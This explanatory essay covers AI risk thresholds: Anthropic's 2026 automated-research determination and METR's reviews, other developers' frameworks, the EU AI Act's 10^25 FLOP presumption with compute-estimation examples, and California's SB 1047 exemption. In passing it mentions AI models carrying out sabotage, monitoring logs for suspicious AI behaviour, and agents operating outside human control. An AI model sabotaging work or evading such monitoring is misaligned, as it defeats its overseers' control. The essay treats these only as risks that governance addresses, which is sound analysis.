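The company's table of thresholds has largely replaced the old levels with arguments about risk. The industry recommendations still put the burden of persuasion on the developer, who "should make a strong argument" that its systems won't significantly raise the chance of catastrophe. For automated research, though, the threshold counts as met only "if we determine" that it has been. Without that determination the company remains below the threshold, so it now has discretion where the 2025 rule defaulted to the higher tier.

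Some of the earlier caution remains in the definitions. The threshold for misaligned systems in high-stakes settings covers AI that could *plausibly* carry out sabotage with lasting consequences. A model would probably meet that threshold if its developer could not rule out such sabotage, even without a separate rule about doubt.

Either of two conditions meets Anthropic's research threshold. The first is that a model could substitute for all of the company's research scientists and engineers at no more than about five times the cost. The second, "dramatic acceleration", requires that Anthropic "observe or expect" AI capabilities to improve at twice the baseline rate. Automated research must also plausibly account for much of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to accelerate further.

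Doubling the rate of progress means making two years of progress in one. If effective compute normally grows ninefold each year, it would have to grow about 81-fold (9 × 9) in a year. That is much harder than doubling each researcher's output. In *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, Cotra (2026) estimated very roughly that doubling the rate would take a tenfold increase in effective research labour.

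### The November 2026 determination

Anthropic's August 2026 risk report put the acceleration at less than a factor of two, but *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that the unredacted version called it "plausible" that the company exceeded a factor of two overall. METR read the unredacted version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), it agreed that catastrophic risk from the models of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that those models had already crossed the threshold. METR calculated a factor of 1.97 from Anthropic's own figures, though most of the relevant researchers at both organisations leaned towards "not crossed".

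METR also spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's research directly. It found that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks at about twice the earlier pace, and tentatively attributed about 80 percent of the current acceleration to AI (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). Estimates of the new pace ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier one, depending on how METR analysed the benchmarks, and fell to 1.4 times when it included other companies' models.

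The threshold is 2, so that range leaves it largely unclear whether the threshold was crossed. A rule like the 2025 clause would have required Anthropic to show that it was below the threshold, which it could hardly have done on this evidence. Given the same evidence, the 2026 wording allowed Anthropic to wait.

*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) compares three versions of the prospectus Anthropic filed while preparing to sell shares to the public, over which the company's position changed. In the filing of 26 October, Anthropic warned that it might notice a significant acceleration only afterwards. In an amendment on 2 November, it disclosed that this had happened before and that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. In a second amendment on 10 November, it announced that it had met the threshold, "based on what we expect from future models and our overall rate of progress",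 and not on what it had observed in current models.

The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated 9 November, states that Anthropic did not think this model had met the threshold, "though this assessment is uncertain", and that the model did not seem close to replacing the company's researchers. The two documents are compatible, because the card concerns a single model and the other document concerns the company's expected rate of progress. But a customer who read only the card would not have learned that Anthropic was about to declare the threshold met.

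Anthropic had accepted the higher tier for Opus 4 because it could not clear a model it had already built, but this time it did so because of models it had yet to build. This is reasonable because benchmarks show faster progress only after the research behind it has taken place, so a company that waits for them will act late. But outsiders can't check a forecast they haven't seen. Zinner notes that the filing does not identify the future models or give the expected acceleration, and that METR could not publish some of Anthropic's forecasts.

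Meeting the threshold may also change less than one would expect. Anthropic's plan for it includes ambitious security research, detailed logs of its AI development that AI checks for suspicious behaviour, and systematic checks of its models' alignment. According to a footnote in the 2026 policy, the column listing these measures only summarises commitments found elsewhere, and Anthropic had launched the security projects by April. The clearest consequence is probably external review, because the threshold is intended to match the policy's definition of "highly capable" models, which are the subject of its section on external review. In the November filing, Anthropic was still "evaluating the implications".

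### Other developers' defaults

In their 2025 frameworks, the other large developers mostly left the handling of inconclusive tests to discretion. They revise these documents too, so the details may have changed.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's framework sets threshold scores on automated tests to flag models that may have reached its "High" or "Critical" level. An internal Safety Advisory Group then determines whether the model has reached that level or asks for deeper research, and the company's leadership makes the final decision. OpenAI used this discretion cautiously in July 2025, when it treated its ChatGPT agent as High in biology while stating that it had no definitive evidence that the system met the definition. Anthropic had done much the same with Opus 4.

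Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets an alert threshold below each critical capability level to give early warning and a safety margin. A model that reaches the threshold gets a closer assessment and a response plan. Reaching it does not by itself put the model in the higher tier, so this framework also leaves that decision to the company's discretion.

Microsoft screens models with benchmarks and examines strong performers more closely before rating their risk. Under its February 2025 framework, Meta assesses whether a model would significantly help to bring about a defined catastrophe, or would uniquely enable one. In practice, a model at either company stays in the lower risk tier unless an assessment finds a reason to move it up.

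xAI has set numerical limits, for example that its models should answer fewer than one in 20 of certain harmful requests. That measures whether the finished product refuses, not what the underlying model can do, so a presumption about capability has little place in such a rule.

### Do companies move the thresholds?

Critics complain that companies rewrite their thresholds when models get near them, and they can cite Anthropic as an example. In early February 2026, Anthropic was struggling to rule out that its models could automate the work of one entry-level researcher. It replaced its policy later that month, and by July the comparable test was whether models could replace its entire research and engineering staff.

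The rewrite also dropped the pledge to pause. Under the earlier policies, Anthropic would stop training a model past a certain threshold unless it could be certain of safety, according to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. A commenter on *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, a post defending the change, recalled Anthropic employees describing the policy as an explicit commitment that he should hold the company to.

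Anthropic replies that if one developer stops alone, less careful developers may simply take the lead. An Anthropic executive told TIME that it made no sense to make unilateral commitments "if competitors are blazing ahead". *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, by the AI governance research institute GovAI, partly accepts this argument and says it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to make promises it won't keep. It also warns that other developers may use the rewrite as an excuse to weaken their own commitments.

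The November determination counts somewhat against the critics. Anthropic declared the rewritten policy's acceleration route met within nine months of the rewrite. A company interested only in avoiding its thresholds could have relied on the 1.4 estimate and made no declaration.

### Judgement in place of tests

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) complains in *Fable and Mythos 5.2* that Anthropic collects a lot of data and then decides by "vibes", though he thinks most of the decisions are good. He accepts the company's view that Mythos 5.2 falls short of Anthropic's higher biological threshold, but rejects its view that the model had not triggered the threshold for AI research.

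In the biological tests, teams of experts worked through research problems with the model's help. Graders estimated that reproducing the teams' reports without the model would have taken 15 working days, up from 8.4 for the earlier Claude Opus 5.5. Yet no report scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility, and the model often overestimated how new its ideas were. These results are informative, but Mowshowitz points out that readers don't know what higher number would have triggered the threshold. Without that number, a developer can describe almost any gradual improvement as not quite enough.

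Anthropic concedes much of this. In its 2026 policy, the company says it cannot yet specify which evaluations will show that a model has passed a threshold, and gives this as a reason for relying on argument. METR's evaluators have run into the same difficulty. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) titled a November post *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure*. Judgement is probably unavoidable at this stage, but a default matters most where judgement is weakest, and Anthropic removed its explicit default just as its tests were becoming less useful.

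### Who can check

A safety framework is a voluntary policy, and outsiders generally can't enforce its defaults. Anthropic handles its legal obligations in separate compliance documents. American securities law, however, can make a company liable for material misstatements in its prospectus, which may be partly why Anthropic made its plainest statement about the threshold there.

Anthropic has responded to the lack of enforcement with outside review, and it recommends that third parties eventually decide whether developers' safety arguments are good enough. Its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body meant to represent the public interest in the company's governance, can request reviews of risk reports and approves the reviewers. Mowshowitz noted in *Anthropic Risk Report* that the Trust had not requested a review of the August report.

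METR reviewed parts of that report anyway. Anthropic could redact METR's review of the February report or veto its publication, but it did neither. It had the same powers over a lighter review in October by Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, and again redacted nothing.

METR had far more access for its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), including unpublished data and interviews with about 15 employees. It could freely share its main conclusions about risk and disclose that redactions had occurred. But Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. This worry may well be legitimate, since the evidence concerned how to do AI research quickly. Relying on METR's word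 instead of Anthropic's is an improvement, but the public still can't check either.

Google, Meta and OpenAI joined Anthropic in a pilot exercise that assessed the risk that AI agents inside the four companies might operate outside human control. METR describes the exercise in its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. The exercise did not give METR the power to move any model into a higher tier.

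## How 10^25 FLOP became the EU's trigger for presumed systemic risk

Safety frameworks depend on a developer's judgement of its own tests. In late 2023, while Anthropic and OpenAI were publishing the first of these frameworks, EU legislators were negotiating over a trigger that needs no tests. They settled on training compute, with a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The AI Act presumes that a model trained with more compute than that has high-impact capabilities. A model with those capabilities is classified as a systemic-risk model, and its provider has extra duties.

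### The negotiations of late 2023

The Commission's 2021 proposal barely addressed the developers of general-purpose models. Parliament's position of June 2023 would have put duties on the provider of every "foundation model", then the usual term for a large model on which other companies build products. France and Germany wanted much lighter duties. In November 2023 they proposed a single category of foundation model, subject to self-regulation, according to the International Bar Association's *The regulation of foundation models in the EU AI Act*.

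Spain, which then held the rotating presidency of the Council, sought a compromise that divided models into two classes. Its draft of 28 November, printed in the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation* (2023), presumed high-impact capabilities above 10^26 FLOP, ten times the final figure. It also presumed that a model had a significant impact on the EU market once it was available to 10,000 registered business users in the EU. The provider could contest either presumption with "sufficiently substantiated arguments", a phrase the Act also uses. Agence Europe's *AI Act, Spanish Presidency of EU Council fine-tunes its compromise* reported that France, Germany and Italy still did not support the presidency's approach as national ambassadors prepared to discuss it on 1 December.

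By 7 December the compute threshold was 10^25 FLOP. *Regulating Foundation Models in the AI Act* (Kutterer, 2024) relies on a leaked presidency text of that date to describe the political agreement reached the next day. The number of business users had become one of several factors for the Commission to weigh. The November draft had required every provider of a general-purpose model to evaluate it, but the December agreement required this only for systemic-risk models, so the compute threshold now largely determined which providers had to evaluate their models.

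The reason for the tenfold cut is unclear. According to Techzine's *EU lets AI developers determine whether to comply with strictest AI Act*, the Commission told reporters afterwards that the criterion was meant to include important generative models, but suggested that nobody had discussed whether existing models met it. "We will see what the companies will assess," it said. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), specialists writing for the Commission's own Joint Research Centre, could only guess in *Training Compute Thresholds* that the figure was "likely" meant to capture models that matched the most advanced ones at the time of drafting.

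Compute estimates for models at the time support that guess. OpenAI had not disclosed the training compute of GPT-4, its leading model, but the research group Epoch AI put it at about 2 × 10^25 FLOP. Epoch's estimate for Gemini Ultra, which Google announced on 6 December as the final round of negotiations opened, was about 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Meta's Llama 2, a prominent openly released model, was trained on less than 10^24 FLOP. A threshold of 10^25 covered the two leading models and very little else, and a threshold of 10^26 would probably have covered no announced model.

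### The American line at 10^26

The United States already used the higher figure. President Biden's executive order of 30 October 2023 required the Commerce Department to collect reports from companies training models with more than 10^26 operations. The companies had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights and how the model had performed in safety tests. For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23. President Trump revoked the order in January 2025.

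The US threshold simply determined who was covered, so a company above it had to report even if its model was harmless. That was tolerable because the executive order required little more than information. The EU attached heavier duties to a threshold one-tenth as high and let providers contest the classification.

Erben and colleagues report that the training compute of notable models grew four- to fivefold a year between 2018 and 2024. At that pace, compute increases tenfold in 17 to 20 months, so a company whose largest model had just crossed the EU threshold could expect to reach the American one, which is ten times higher, within two years.

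### From compute to systemic-risk status

The AI Act gets from a number of operations to a legal status through four provisions, which the European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) quote and interpret:

1. Article 51(2) presumes that a model has high-impact capabilities if its cumulative training compute is greater than 10^25 FLOP.
2. Article 3(64) defines these as capabilities that match or exceed those recorded in the most advanced general-purpose models.
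3. Article 51(1)(a) classifies any model that has them as a systemic-risk model.
4. Article 3(65) defines systemic risk as a risk specific to high-impact capabilities that has a significant impact on the EU market and can spread at scale across the value chain. The impact may come from the model's reach, or from actual or reasonably foreseeable harm to public health, safety, security, fundamental rights or society as a whole.

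Only the first of these steps is a presumption. Once a model has high-impact capabilities, Article 51(1)(a) classifies it without any further inference.

The compute threshold is also fixed, while the meaning of "the most advanced models" changes each year. The European Commission does not read the phrase as a fixed level of ability. A model trained with 2 × 10^25 FLOP was at the frontier in 2023 and would be well behind it now, but it would still trigger the presumption. Article 51(3) lets the Commission adjust the threshold for this reason.

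### One test or two

Lawyers can read high-impact capabilities and systemic risk as two separate tests. The first compares a model with other models, and the second concerns what the model could do to people and markets. Article 3(65) mentions reach, significant impact and spread across the value chain, and those words would add nothing if capability alone established systemic risk. Article 52(2) also supports this reading, because it lets a provider argue that its model presents no systemic risk "although it meets that requirement". On this reading, a provider could concede that its model is among the most capable and still avoid the classification.

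The drafting history gives some support to the opposite view. The November 2023 draft treated risk as a consequence of capability. It defined a systemic-risk model as one with high-impact capabilities, on the grounds that its developers might not understand its outputs at release and that it might "therefore" raise systemic risks. The final Act dropped that definition but kept the classification rule built on it.

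The European Commission reasons that systemic risk is by definition specific to high-impact capabilities, so a model without them cannot present it. A provider can therefore rebut the presumption by showing that its model lacks those capabilities. The Commission says that models with high-impact capabilities "typically" present systemic risks, but accepts that there may be exceptions. Systemic risk thus remains a separate test, though the Commission plainly expects few models to have the capabilities without presenting the risk.

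Hacker, Edwards and Kasirzadeh (2026), in *AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk*, see no reason why large-scale manipulation or discrimination should count as systemic only when the most advanced models cause it. In finance, where the term originated, systemic risk arises from institutions' dependence on one another, and a modest model embedded in many banks or public agencies could do more damage than a more capable one that few people use. This is a persuasive criticism of the concept, but it fails as a reading of the Act because Article 3(65) expressly requires the risk to be specific to high-impact capabilities.

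### The duties under Article 55

Every provider of a general-purpose model must meet documentation and copyright requirements. The European Commission's *General FAQ* summarises the four duties that Article 55 adds for providers of systemic-risk models. The provider must evaluate the model with standardised protocols and state-of-the-art tools, including adversarial testing, in which testers try to make the model misbehave. It must assess and reduce systemic risks at EU level. It must record serious incidents and report them to the AI Office without undue delay. It must also protect the model and its physical infrastructure against theft and misuse.

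Providers that release a model under a free and open-source licence are normally exempt from some documentation requirements, but not if the model has systemic risk.

### What counts as training compute

Under the annex to the July 2025 guidelines, providers should generally count all computation that contributed or will contribute to the model's capabilities, not just the main training run.

| Counts towards 10^25 | Does not count |
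|---|---|
| Pre-training, fine-tuning and anything else that directly updates the model's parameters | Evaluations and red-teaming that only diagnose the model |
| Generating synthetic training data that is not public, including samples later thrown away | Generating synthetic data that is publicly accessible |
| Training other models whose weights go into this one | Training a "parent" model whose outputs the new model learns from |
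| | Training auxiliary models, such as those that score answers during training |
| | Exploratory research and failed experiments |

A provider that generates 100 synthetic samples and trains on the best 10 must count the computation used to generate all 100. Generating data can take far more computation than training on it. AlphaGo Zero, which learned the board game Go by playing against itself, used about 5.4 × 10^13 FLOP to search for each move and about 10^11 to train on it, according to Erben and colleagues. Counting only parameter updates would have missed more than 99 percent of the computation. AlphaGo Zero was not a general-purpose model, but developers now train language models partly on answers that the models generate themselves.

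The rule on parent models is more lenient. In distillation, a provider trains a smaller model on the outputs of a larger one, the parent, and the smaller model can acquire much of the parent's ability. The provider must count the compute used to generate those outputs, unless they are public, but not the far larger amount used to train the parent.

### Estimating the total

A provider may use any method that it believes is accurate to within 30 percent. The European Commission describes two.

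The hardware-based method multiplies the number of chips (N) by the time they ran in seconds (L), their peak speed in operations per second (H) and the average share of that speed actually used (U):

C = N × L × H × U

One of the Commission's examples is an image generator whose developer reported 200,000 chip-hours. At a peak speed of 3 × 10^14 operations per second and 50 percent utilisation, that comes to about 10^23 FLOP. The annex uses a peak speed of 9.89 × 10^14 operations per second for Nvidia's H100 chip, so 10,000 H100s at 50 percent utilisation would reach the 10^25 threshold in a little over 23 days.

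The architecture-based method counts the operations that the model's design requires. For large language models of the standard "dense" kind, which use all their parameters on every token, it gives the usual estimate from parameters (P) and training tokens (D):

C ≈ 6 × P × D

The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to process the token and about four to work out how the parameter should change.

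A model with 70 billion parameters trained on 15 trillion tokens comes out below the line:

6 × (70 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 6.3 × 10^24 FLOP

A model with 405 billion parameters trained on 15.6 trillion tokens, the size of Meta's largest Llama 3 model, comes out well above it:

6 × (405 × 10^9) × (15.6 × 10^12) ≈ 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP

The 30 percent margin doesn't affect either result, because it could matter only for estimates between roughly 7.7 × 10^24 and 1.4 × 10^25 FLOP. Fine-tuning also makes little difference for the larger model. Erben and colleagues estimate that one main stage of it took about 3.5 × 10^23 FLOP, around 1 percent of the total. But they also cite an estimate that the Chinese company DeepSeek used about 20 percent of the compute for its R1 model on training after the main run, and a share that large could push a model just below the threshold over it.

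Suppose the developer of the smaller model also trained it on a trillion tokens of private text generated by the larger one. Generating text takes about two operations per parameter per token, so this adds 2 × (405 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 8 × 10^23 FLOP. Training on the text adds 6 × (70 × 10^9) × 10^12, or about 4 × 10^23. The smaller model's total rises to about 7.5 × 10^24, still under the threshold, even though the larger model's training compute was nearly four times the threshold.

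### The case for compute, and the first objection

Training compute is attractive as a trigger mainly because developers can estimate it before there is a model to test. The European Commission therefore expects providers to make this estimate before training begins.

Counting FLOP also takes little effort, and the threshold is high enough to spare small companies from having to contest it. The European Commission's *General Purpose AI Models in the AI Act* (2024) estimated that a training run at the threshold cost tens of millions of euros and said that only a handful of companies were developing systemic-risk models.

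The AI Office's *Targeted consultation in preparation of the Commission guidelines to clarify the scope*, from April 2025, describes compute as "an imperfect proxy" but the best metric for legal certainty, and benchmarks as "too immature" for reliable classification. It was discussing a lower threshold, which separates general-purpose models from narrower ones. For that threshold, the Office proposed another rebuttable presumption, at 10^22 FLOP for models that generate text or images. The final guidelines raised the figure to 10^23 and called it an "indicative criterion" instead. The new label was probably wise, because non-binding guidelines could hardly have shifted a legal burden onto providers.

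A compute figure is also fairly hard to dispute, since anyone with the records can check one estimation method against the other. Erben and colleagues compared the two methods across 23 estimates and found that the results differed by a factor of about 1.4 on average. That difference is small compared with the tenfold steps in which lawmakers set thresholds, but it exceeds the 30 percent margin. A provider just above the threshold by one method might be below it by the other, and the guidelines let the provider choose which to use. Erben and colleagues had proposed requiring both methods and averaging the results, which would have removed that choice. They also doubted that regulators could detect an undeclared training run, because the Commission's power to obtain records from cloud providers is unclear.

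The first objection to the threshold was that compute is only a rough guide to ability. Kutterer raised it within weeks of the political agreement, but she mistakenly described FLOPs as a measure of a computer's speed and expected better hardware to make them less precise. The Act counts total operations, and a faster chip only completes them sooner. Better hardware makes 10^25 FLOP cheaper to reach, so more companies reach it, but it doesn't change what a given amount of computation can achieve.

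Better data and training methods can make a model more capable with little extra compute, and evidence of this existed in 2023. Erben and colleagues describe an experiment from that year in which fine-tuning a 1.3-billion-parameter model on high-quality synthetic data raised its score on a standard test of school mathematics from 45 to 68 percent. The fine-tuning used about 2 percent as much compute as the original training. The experiment shows that a developer could add a particular skill with little extra compute, and a dangerous capability may be a skill of this kind. However, small models like this one did not gain the same flexibility across subjects as large ones, so the experiment doesn't show that compute had stopped mattering.

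## California's SB 1047 and the exemption it dropped in 2024

California state senator Scott Wiener introduced Senate Bill 1047, an AI safety bill, on 7 February 2024, two months after EU negotiators settled on a threshold of 10^25 FLOP. The bill put duties on companies that trained models with more than 10^26 operations, ten times the EU figure. Early drafts exempted a developer from most of these duties if it determined that its model had no "hazardous capability", such as the ability to help someone kill large numbers of people with a biological weapon. This exemption worked like a right to rebut a presumption, though the bill didn't use that word. A model above the threshold was subject to the duties until its developer made that determination.

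No developer used the clause. An Assembly committee removed it in June 2024, the Legislature passed the rest of the bill at the end of August, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on 29 September.

### Which models the bill covered

The duties applied to a "covered model", a term lawmakers repeatedly redefined. The original text of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Systems Act* (2024) defined it as a model trained with more than 10^26 operations in 2024, or one likely to perform similarly on common benchmarks. A further clause covered models that fell short on one benchmark but had similar general capability, so a developer couldn't avoid the definition by doing badly on a single test.

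The performance clause addressed the objection that compute is only a rough guide to ability, but it made the rule harder to apply. A developer can count operations but has to guess how its model will compare with a hypothetical one. By 8 April, the California Legislature had clarified the wording so that the bill covered every model trained with more than 10^26 operations, and any smaller one expected to match what that much compute achieved in 2024.

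On 5 June lawmakers replaced the performance clause with a cost threshold. The California Legislature's amended *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) covered a model only if it used more than 10^26 operations and the computing power cost more than $100 million at average cloud prices.

In *SB 1047 Is Weakened*, Mowshowitz thought the $100 million price threshold had effectively replaced the compute threshold. He cited a rough estimate that 10^26 operations cost $70 million, which means $100 million buys about 1.4 × 10^26 operations, or about 2.9 × 10^26 if the price halves. The June bill would therefore have stopped covering larger and larger models as computing got cheaper, whereas the April bill would have covered more models as methods improved. Mowshowitz still hoped the change would matter little, because the biggest models would soon cost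 far more than $100 million.

Under any of these definitions, the bill applied mainly to future models. *SB 1047* (2024), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis for a hearing on 18 June, estimated that the most advanced models of the time had used about a tenth of the threshold.

### What counted as a hazardous capability

A hazardous capability was the capability of a covered model to be used to enable any of these harms:

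- mass casualties from a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon
- at least $500 million of damage from cyberattacks on critical infrastructure
- at least $500 million of damage by a model acting autonomously in a way that would be a crime if a person did it
- other threats to public safety and security of comparable severity

The capability counted only if the harm would be "significantly more difficult to cause without access to a covered model". Without that condition, a model that repeated textbook chemistry might have qualified.

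The 5 June text changed the baseline for comparison to include any help people could get from exempted models. Mowshowitz welcomed this because a comparison with having no covered model at all could have become absurd. But the new baseline could also rise gradually. If each new model made a cyberattack slightly easier than the last exempted one did, no single step would be significant, so every model in the series could be exempt even though an attack would end up far easier than it was at the start.

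A capability also counted if it would appear only after outside experts modified the model to bring it out, so a developer couldn't clear a model just by showing that it refused dangerous requests.

### From "exclude the possibility" to "reasonable assurance"

The February bill called the developer's finding a "positive safety determination". To make one, a developer had to "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability or might come close to one. The developer also had to allow for a reasonable safety margin and for later modification of the model. Every developer of a covered model had to decide before training whether it could make this determination. If it couldn't, it could still train the model under the bill's full duties.

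On 16 April the California Legislature renamed the finding a "limited duty exemption" and made attempting it optional by changing "shall determine" to "may determine". It reworded the standard on 5 June.

| Text | Covered model | What the developer had to show |
|---|---|---|
| 7 February | Over 10^26 operations in 2024, or similar performance | It can "reasonably exclude the possibility" of a hazardous capability |
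| 8 April | Over 10^26 operations, or performance matching a 2024 model of that size | Same |
| 16 April | Same | Same, but the developer need not attempt it before training |
| 5 June | Over 10^26 operations and over $100 million | "Reasonable assurance" that the model has no hazardous capability |
| 20 June | Same, plus some heavily fine-tuned models | No exemption available |

Under a definition added on 5 June, reasonable assurance "does not mean full certainty or practical certainty". Mowshowitz saw this as a clarification, and the word "reasonably" had been in the bill from the start. Still, excluding a possibility sounds harder than giving reasonable assurance against it. A developer whose tests left a 5 percent chance that its model could help with a weapon might have offered reasonable assurance that it couldn't, but would have struggled to claim that it had excluded the possibility.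 No version of the bill set a numerical threshold for either standard.

### How a developer would have cleared a model

A developer could claim the exemption before training or after it, on different evidence.

Because a model cannot be tested before it is trained, a planned model qualified for the exemption if it would be weaker than one already treated as safe. That could be a non-covered model that "manifestly" lacked hazardous capabilities, or another exempt model. The February version required only that the planned model score lower on all relevant benchmarks. By 8 April, the bill also required that it have no greater general capability.

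A developer at the frontier had no such model to cite, so the duties applied when it began training. It had to protect the model against theft, be able to shut it down completely, and write a safety and security protocol. After training, it had to test the model's capabilities, and most of the duties ended if the results supported an exemption.

The protocol had to specify in advance which tests and results would be enough to clear the model. It also had to explain how the tests allowed for the safety margin and for the possibility that outside experts would modify the model, with enough detail for third parties to repeat the tests. These requirements were stricter than the developers' own safety frameworks, but the developer wrote the protocol, and the bill didn't set the size of the safety margin.

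Later modification was probably the hardest thing to allow for. The bill defined it to include further training, access to tools or data, the removal of safeguards, and combination with other software. Enough further training can turn almost any model into a different one, and the bill set no limit on fine-tuning until 5 June.

The developer itself decided, before or after training, whether a model qualified for the exemption. It had to send a certification explaining its grounds to the Frontier Model Division, a planned agency within the state's Department of Technology, but it didn't need the agency's approval. If the exemption was based on testing, the certification had to include the methods and results. The developer could file it up to 30 days after putting the model into public or commercial use, so the agency might have seen the evidence only after release.

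The provider also decides alone whether its system exits the EU's high-risk list. California's version was stricter because the agency would have received the developer's reasons without asking for them, and a false statement could have been a crime.

### A model weaker than an exempted one

Suppose the text of 16 April had become law. Company A has trained a model with 3 × 10^26 operations, tested it and claimed an exemption. Company B plans a model with 500 billion parameters and 50 trillion tokens of training data:

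6 × (500 × 10^9) × (50 × 10^12) = 1.5 × 10^26 FLOP

B's model is therefore covered, and without an exemption B must have its safeguards and protocol in place before training starts.

B trains some small versions of the model and extrapolates from their scores. Three benchmarks are relevant.

| Benchmark | A's exempted model | B's forecast | B's result after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Science questions | 80 | 74 | 75 |
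| Programming | 70 | 66 | 73 |
| Long tasks with tools | 55 | 48 | 50 |

The forecast is lower on all three, and B has no reason to expect greater general capability, so it may claim the exemption, submit its certification and train the model without a protocol. B doesn't have to run its own tests for dangerous capabilities.

After training, B's model scores higher than A's at programming, and one higher score is enough to invalidate the comparison. B must report the error within 30 days of finishing the training and stop operating the model until it meets the ordinary duties. If B does both, it counts as having complied with the bill. B can then test the model directly and may well qualify for a new exemption based on the results.

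With the comparison, A's work would not have had to be repeated for B, but B's exemption would have depended on A's. The bill left open what would happen to B if A's exemption turned out to be wrong.

### Perjury, fines and honest mistakes

The developer had to certify its exemption under penalty of perjury. Perjury generally requires a knowingly false statement, so an officer who believed the company's tests would not have committed perjury just because the certification was wrong.

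Civil penalties were a more realistic worry. Under the June text, a court could impose a penalty of up to 10 percent of the market cost of the training compute for a first violation and up to 30 percent for later ones. For a model trained with $150 million of compute, the maximum would have been $15 million and then $45 million.

The February text had no special rule for honest mistakes. The 30-day rule in the example was in the bill by 20 March, according to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024). It covered only exemptions claimed before training, and the 30 days ran from the end of training, so a developer that discovered its error a year later could not have used it.

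Other mistakes made an exemption "unreasonable" if the developer reached the wrong conclusion because it ignored reasonably foreseeable risks or weaknesses in its tests. A weakness was foreseeable if someone else had identified it by the time the developer released the model. That could be another developer of a comparable model, the federal standards agency NIST, the Frontier Model Division, or an independent testing or standards body that either agency had cited. A developer whose exemption was unreasonable still owed all the duties it had skipped.

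This was a fairly good answer to the problem of shallow testing. If other developers had shown that a model does much better with several attempts per task, a company that allowed only one could not have relied on the result. But the bill didn't specify who would have to prove any of this in court. The state attorney general would have been the plaintiff, which suggests that the state would have borne the burden of persuasion. However, a party that relies on an exemption often has to prove that it qualifies.

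### Why the Assembly removed the exemption

For its hearing on 18 June, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection proposed removing the exemption. LegiScan's *Bill Texts* (2024) dates the next version of the bill to 20 June.

The committee found it confusing that developers had to assess a model before it existed. It quoted the California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill and argued that developers couldn't train a model until they knew whether it qualified, which they could learn only by training it. The Chamber called this a "perpetual catch-22" that would stop companies from training frontier models.

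The Chamber had misread the bill. A developer that couldn't claim the exemption in advance could still train the model under the ordinary duties and test it afterwards. Since 16 April, developers hadn't had to consider the exemption before training. The Chamber was right that frontier developers could hardly ever claim the exemption in advance, but that was a reason to apply safeguards during training, which the bill already required.

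The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection also argued that the bill rested on the idea that advanced models are inherently risky above a certain amount of compute, so it made little sense to fully exempt some of them. This is a weak argument against a right of rebuttal, which exists for exceptions to the general tendency. One page earlier, the committee had conceded that models trained with 10^26 operations might be completely harmless.

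The committee proposed that the Frontier Model Division adjust the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. Raising the threshold would remove a whole class of models from the bill's coverage, but a developer would not be able to exempt its own model by showing that it was harmless.

The analysis contains a better argument for removing the exemption elsewhere. The committee described the bill's duties as basic risk assessments, similar to procedures the companies already claimed to follow. If the duties were that light, an exemption from them had little benefit, and removing it would avoid disputes about self-certification.

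### Critics and defenders

Critics of the exemption argued that nobody could prove a model lacked dangerous capabilities, and that an officer who signed the certification would risk a perjury charge if the model later turned out to be dangerous. The difficulty seemed greatest for open models, which anyone can download and alter. The Chamber complained that the bill could make developers liable for uses they could not control, and so discourage them from releasing models openly.

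The perjury objection was overstated, for the reason already given. Proving a negative is difficult, but the June text required only reasonable assurance. A developer behind the frontier could instead have used the comparison.

The objection about open models is harder to answer, because a developer can't recall a model once others have copied it. But the exemption would have let a company publish a large, harmless model without guarding against its misuse, so removing it was a poor result for critics who cared about open release. The committee did make one concession to them by limiting the shutdown duty to copies the developer controlled.

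Shortly before the committee removed the exemption, Mowshowitz wrote that it did an excellent job with false positives, meaning harmless models that happen to exceed the threshold. A developer behind the frontier only had to point out that a stronger model was already exempt. He accused critics of wilfully misrepresenting the clause. Some supporters of the bill later complained that removing the exemption had raised the cost of compliance without improving safety.

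They were right about the cost. Company B would have had to write a protocol before training and, from 2028, pay for an outside audit, even though its model was weaker than one already judged harmless. If the first models above the threshold had proved harmless, as the committee thought possible, many developers would have been in the same position.

The claim about safety is a little too strong. Developers granted themselves the exemption, and some would have done so wrongly. Duties that applied to everyone would have reduced the harm from those mistakes, though much of the extra protection would have gone to the models least likely to need it.

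### What replaced it

After the June amendments, every developer of a covered model had the same duties. Before training, a developer needed security measures, a way to shut the model down, and a protocol giving reasonable assurance that the developer would not produce a model with an unreasonable risk of causing or enabling a "critical harm". Before using or releasing the model, the developer had to assess whether it was reasonably capable of causing such a harm and put reasonable safeguards in place.

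The bill also prohibited developers from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk. The earlier text used the word "refrain" instead. After checking a dictionary, the committee worried that this word might only require developers to try not to release such a model.

The amended bill replaced "hazardous capability" with "critical harm" throughout. Under the earlier version, a developer could earn the exemption only by showing that its model lacked the hazardous capability, however good its safeguards were. Under the new test, it could also rely on safeguards, because a capable model with strong protections may not pose an unreasonable risk. The developer of a weak model could argue that it needed to do little, but the duties would still apply.

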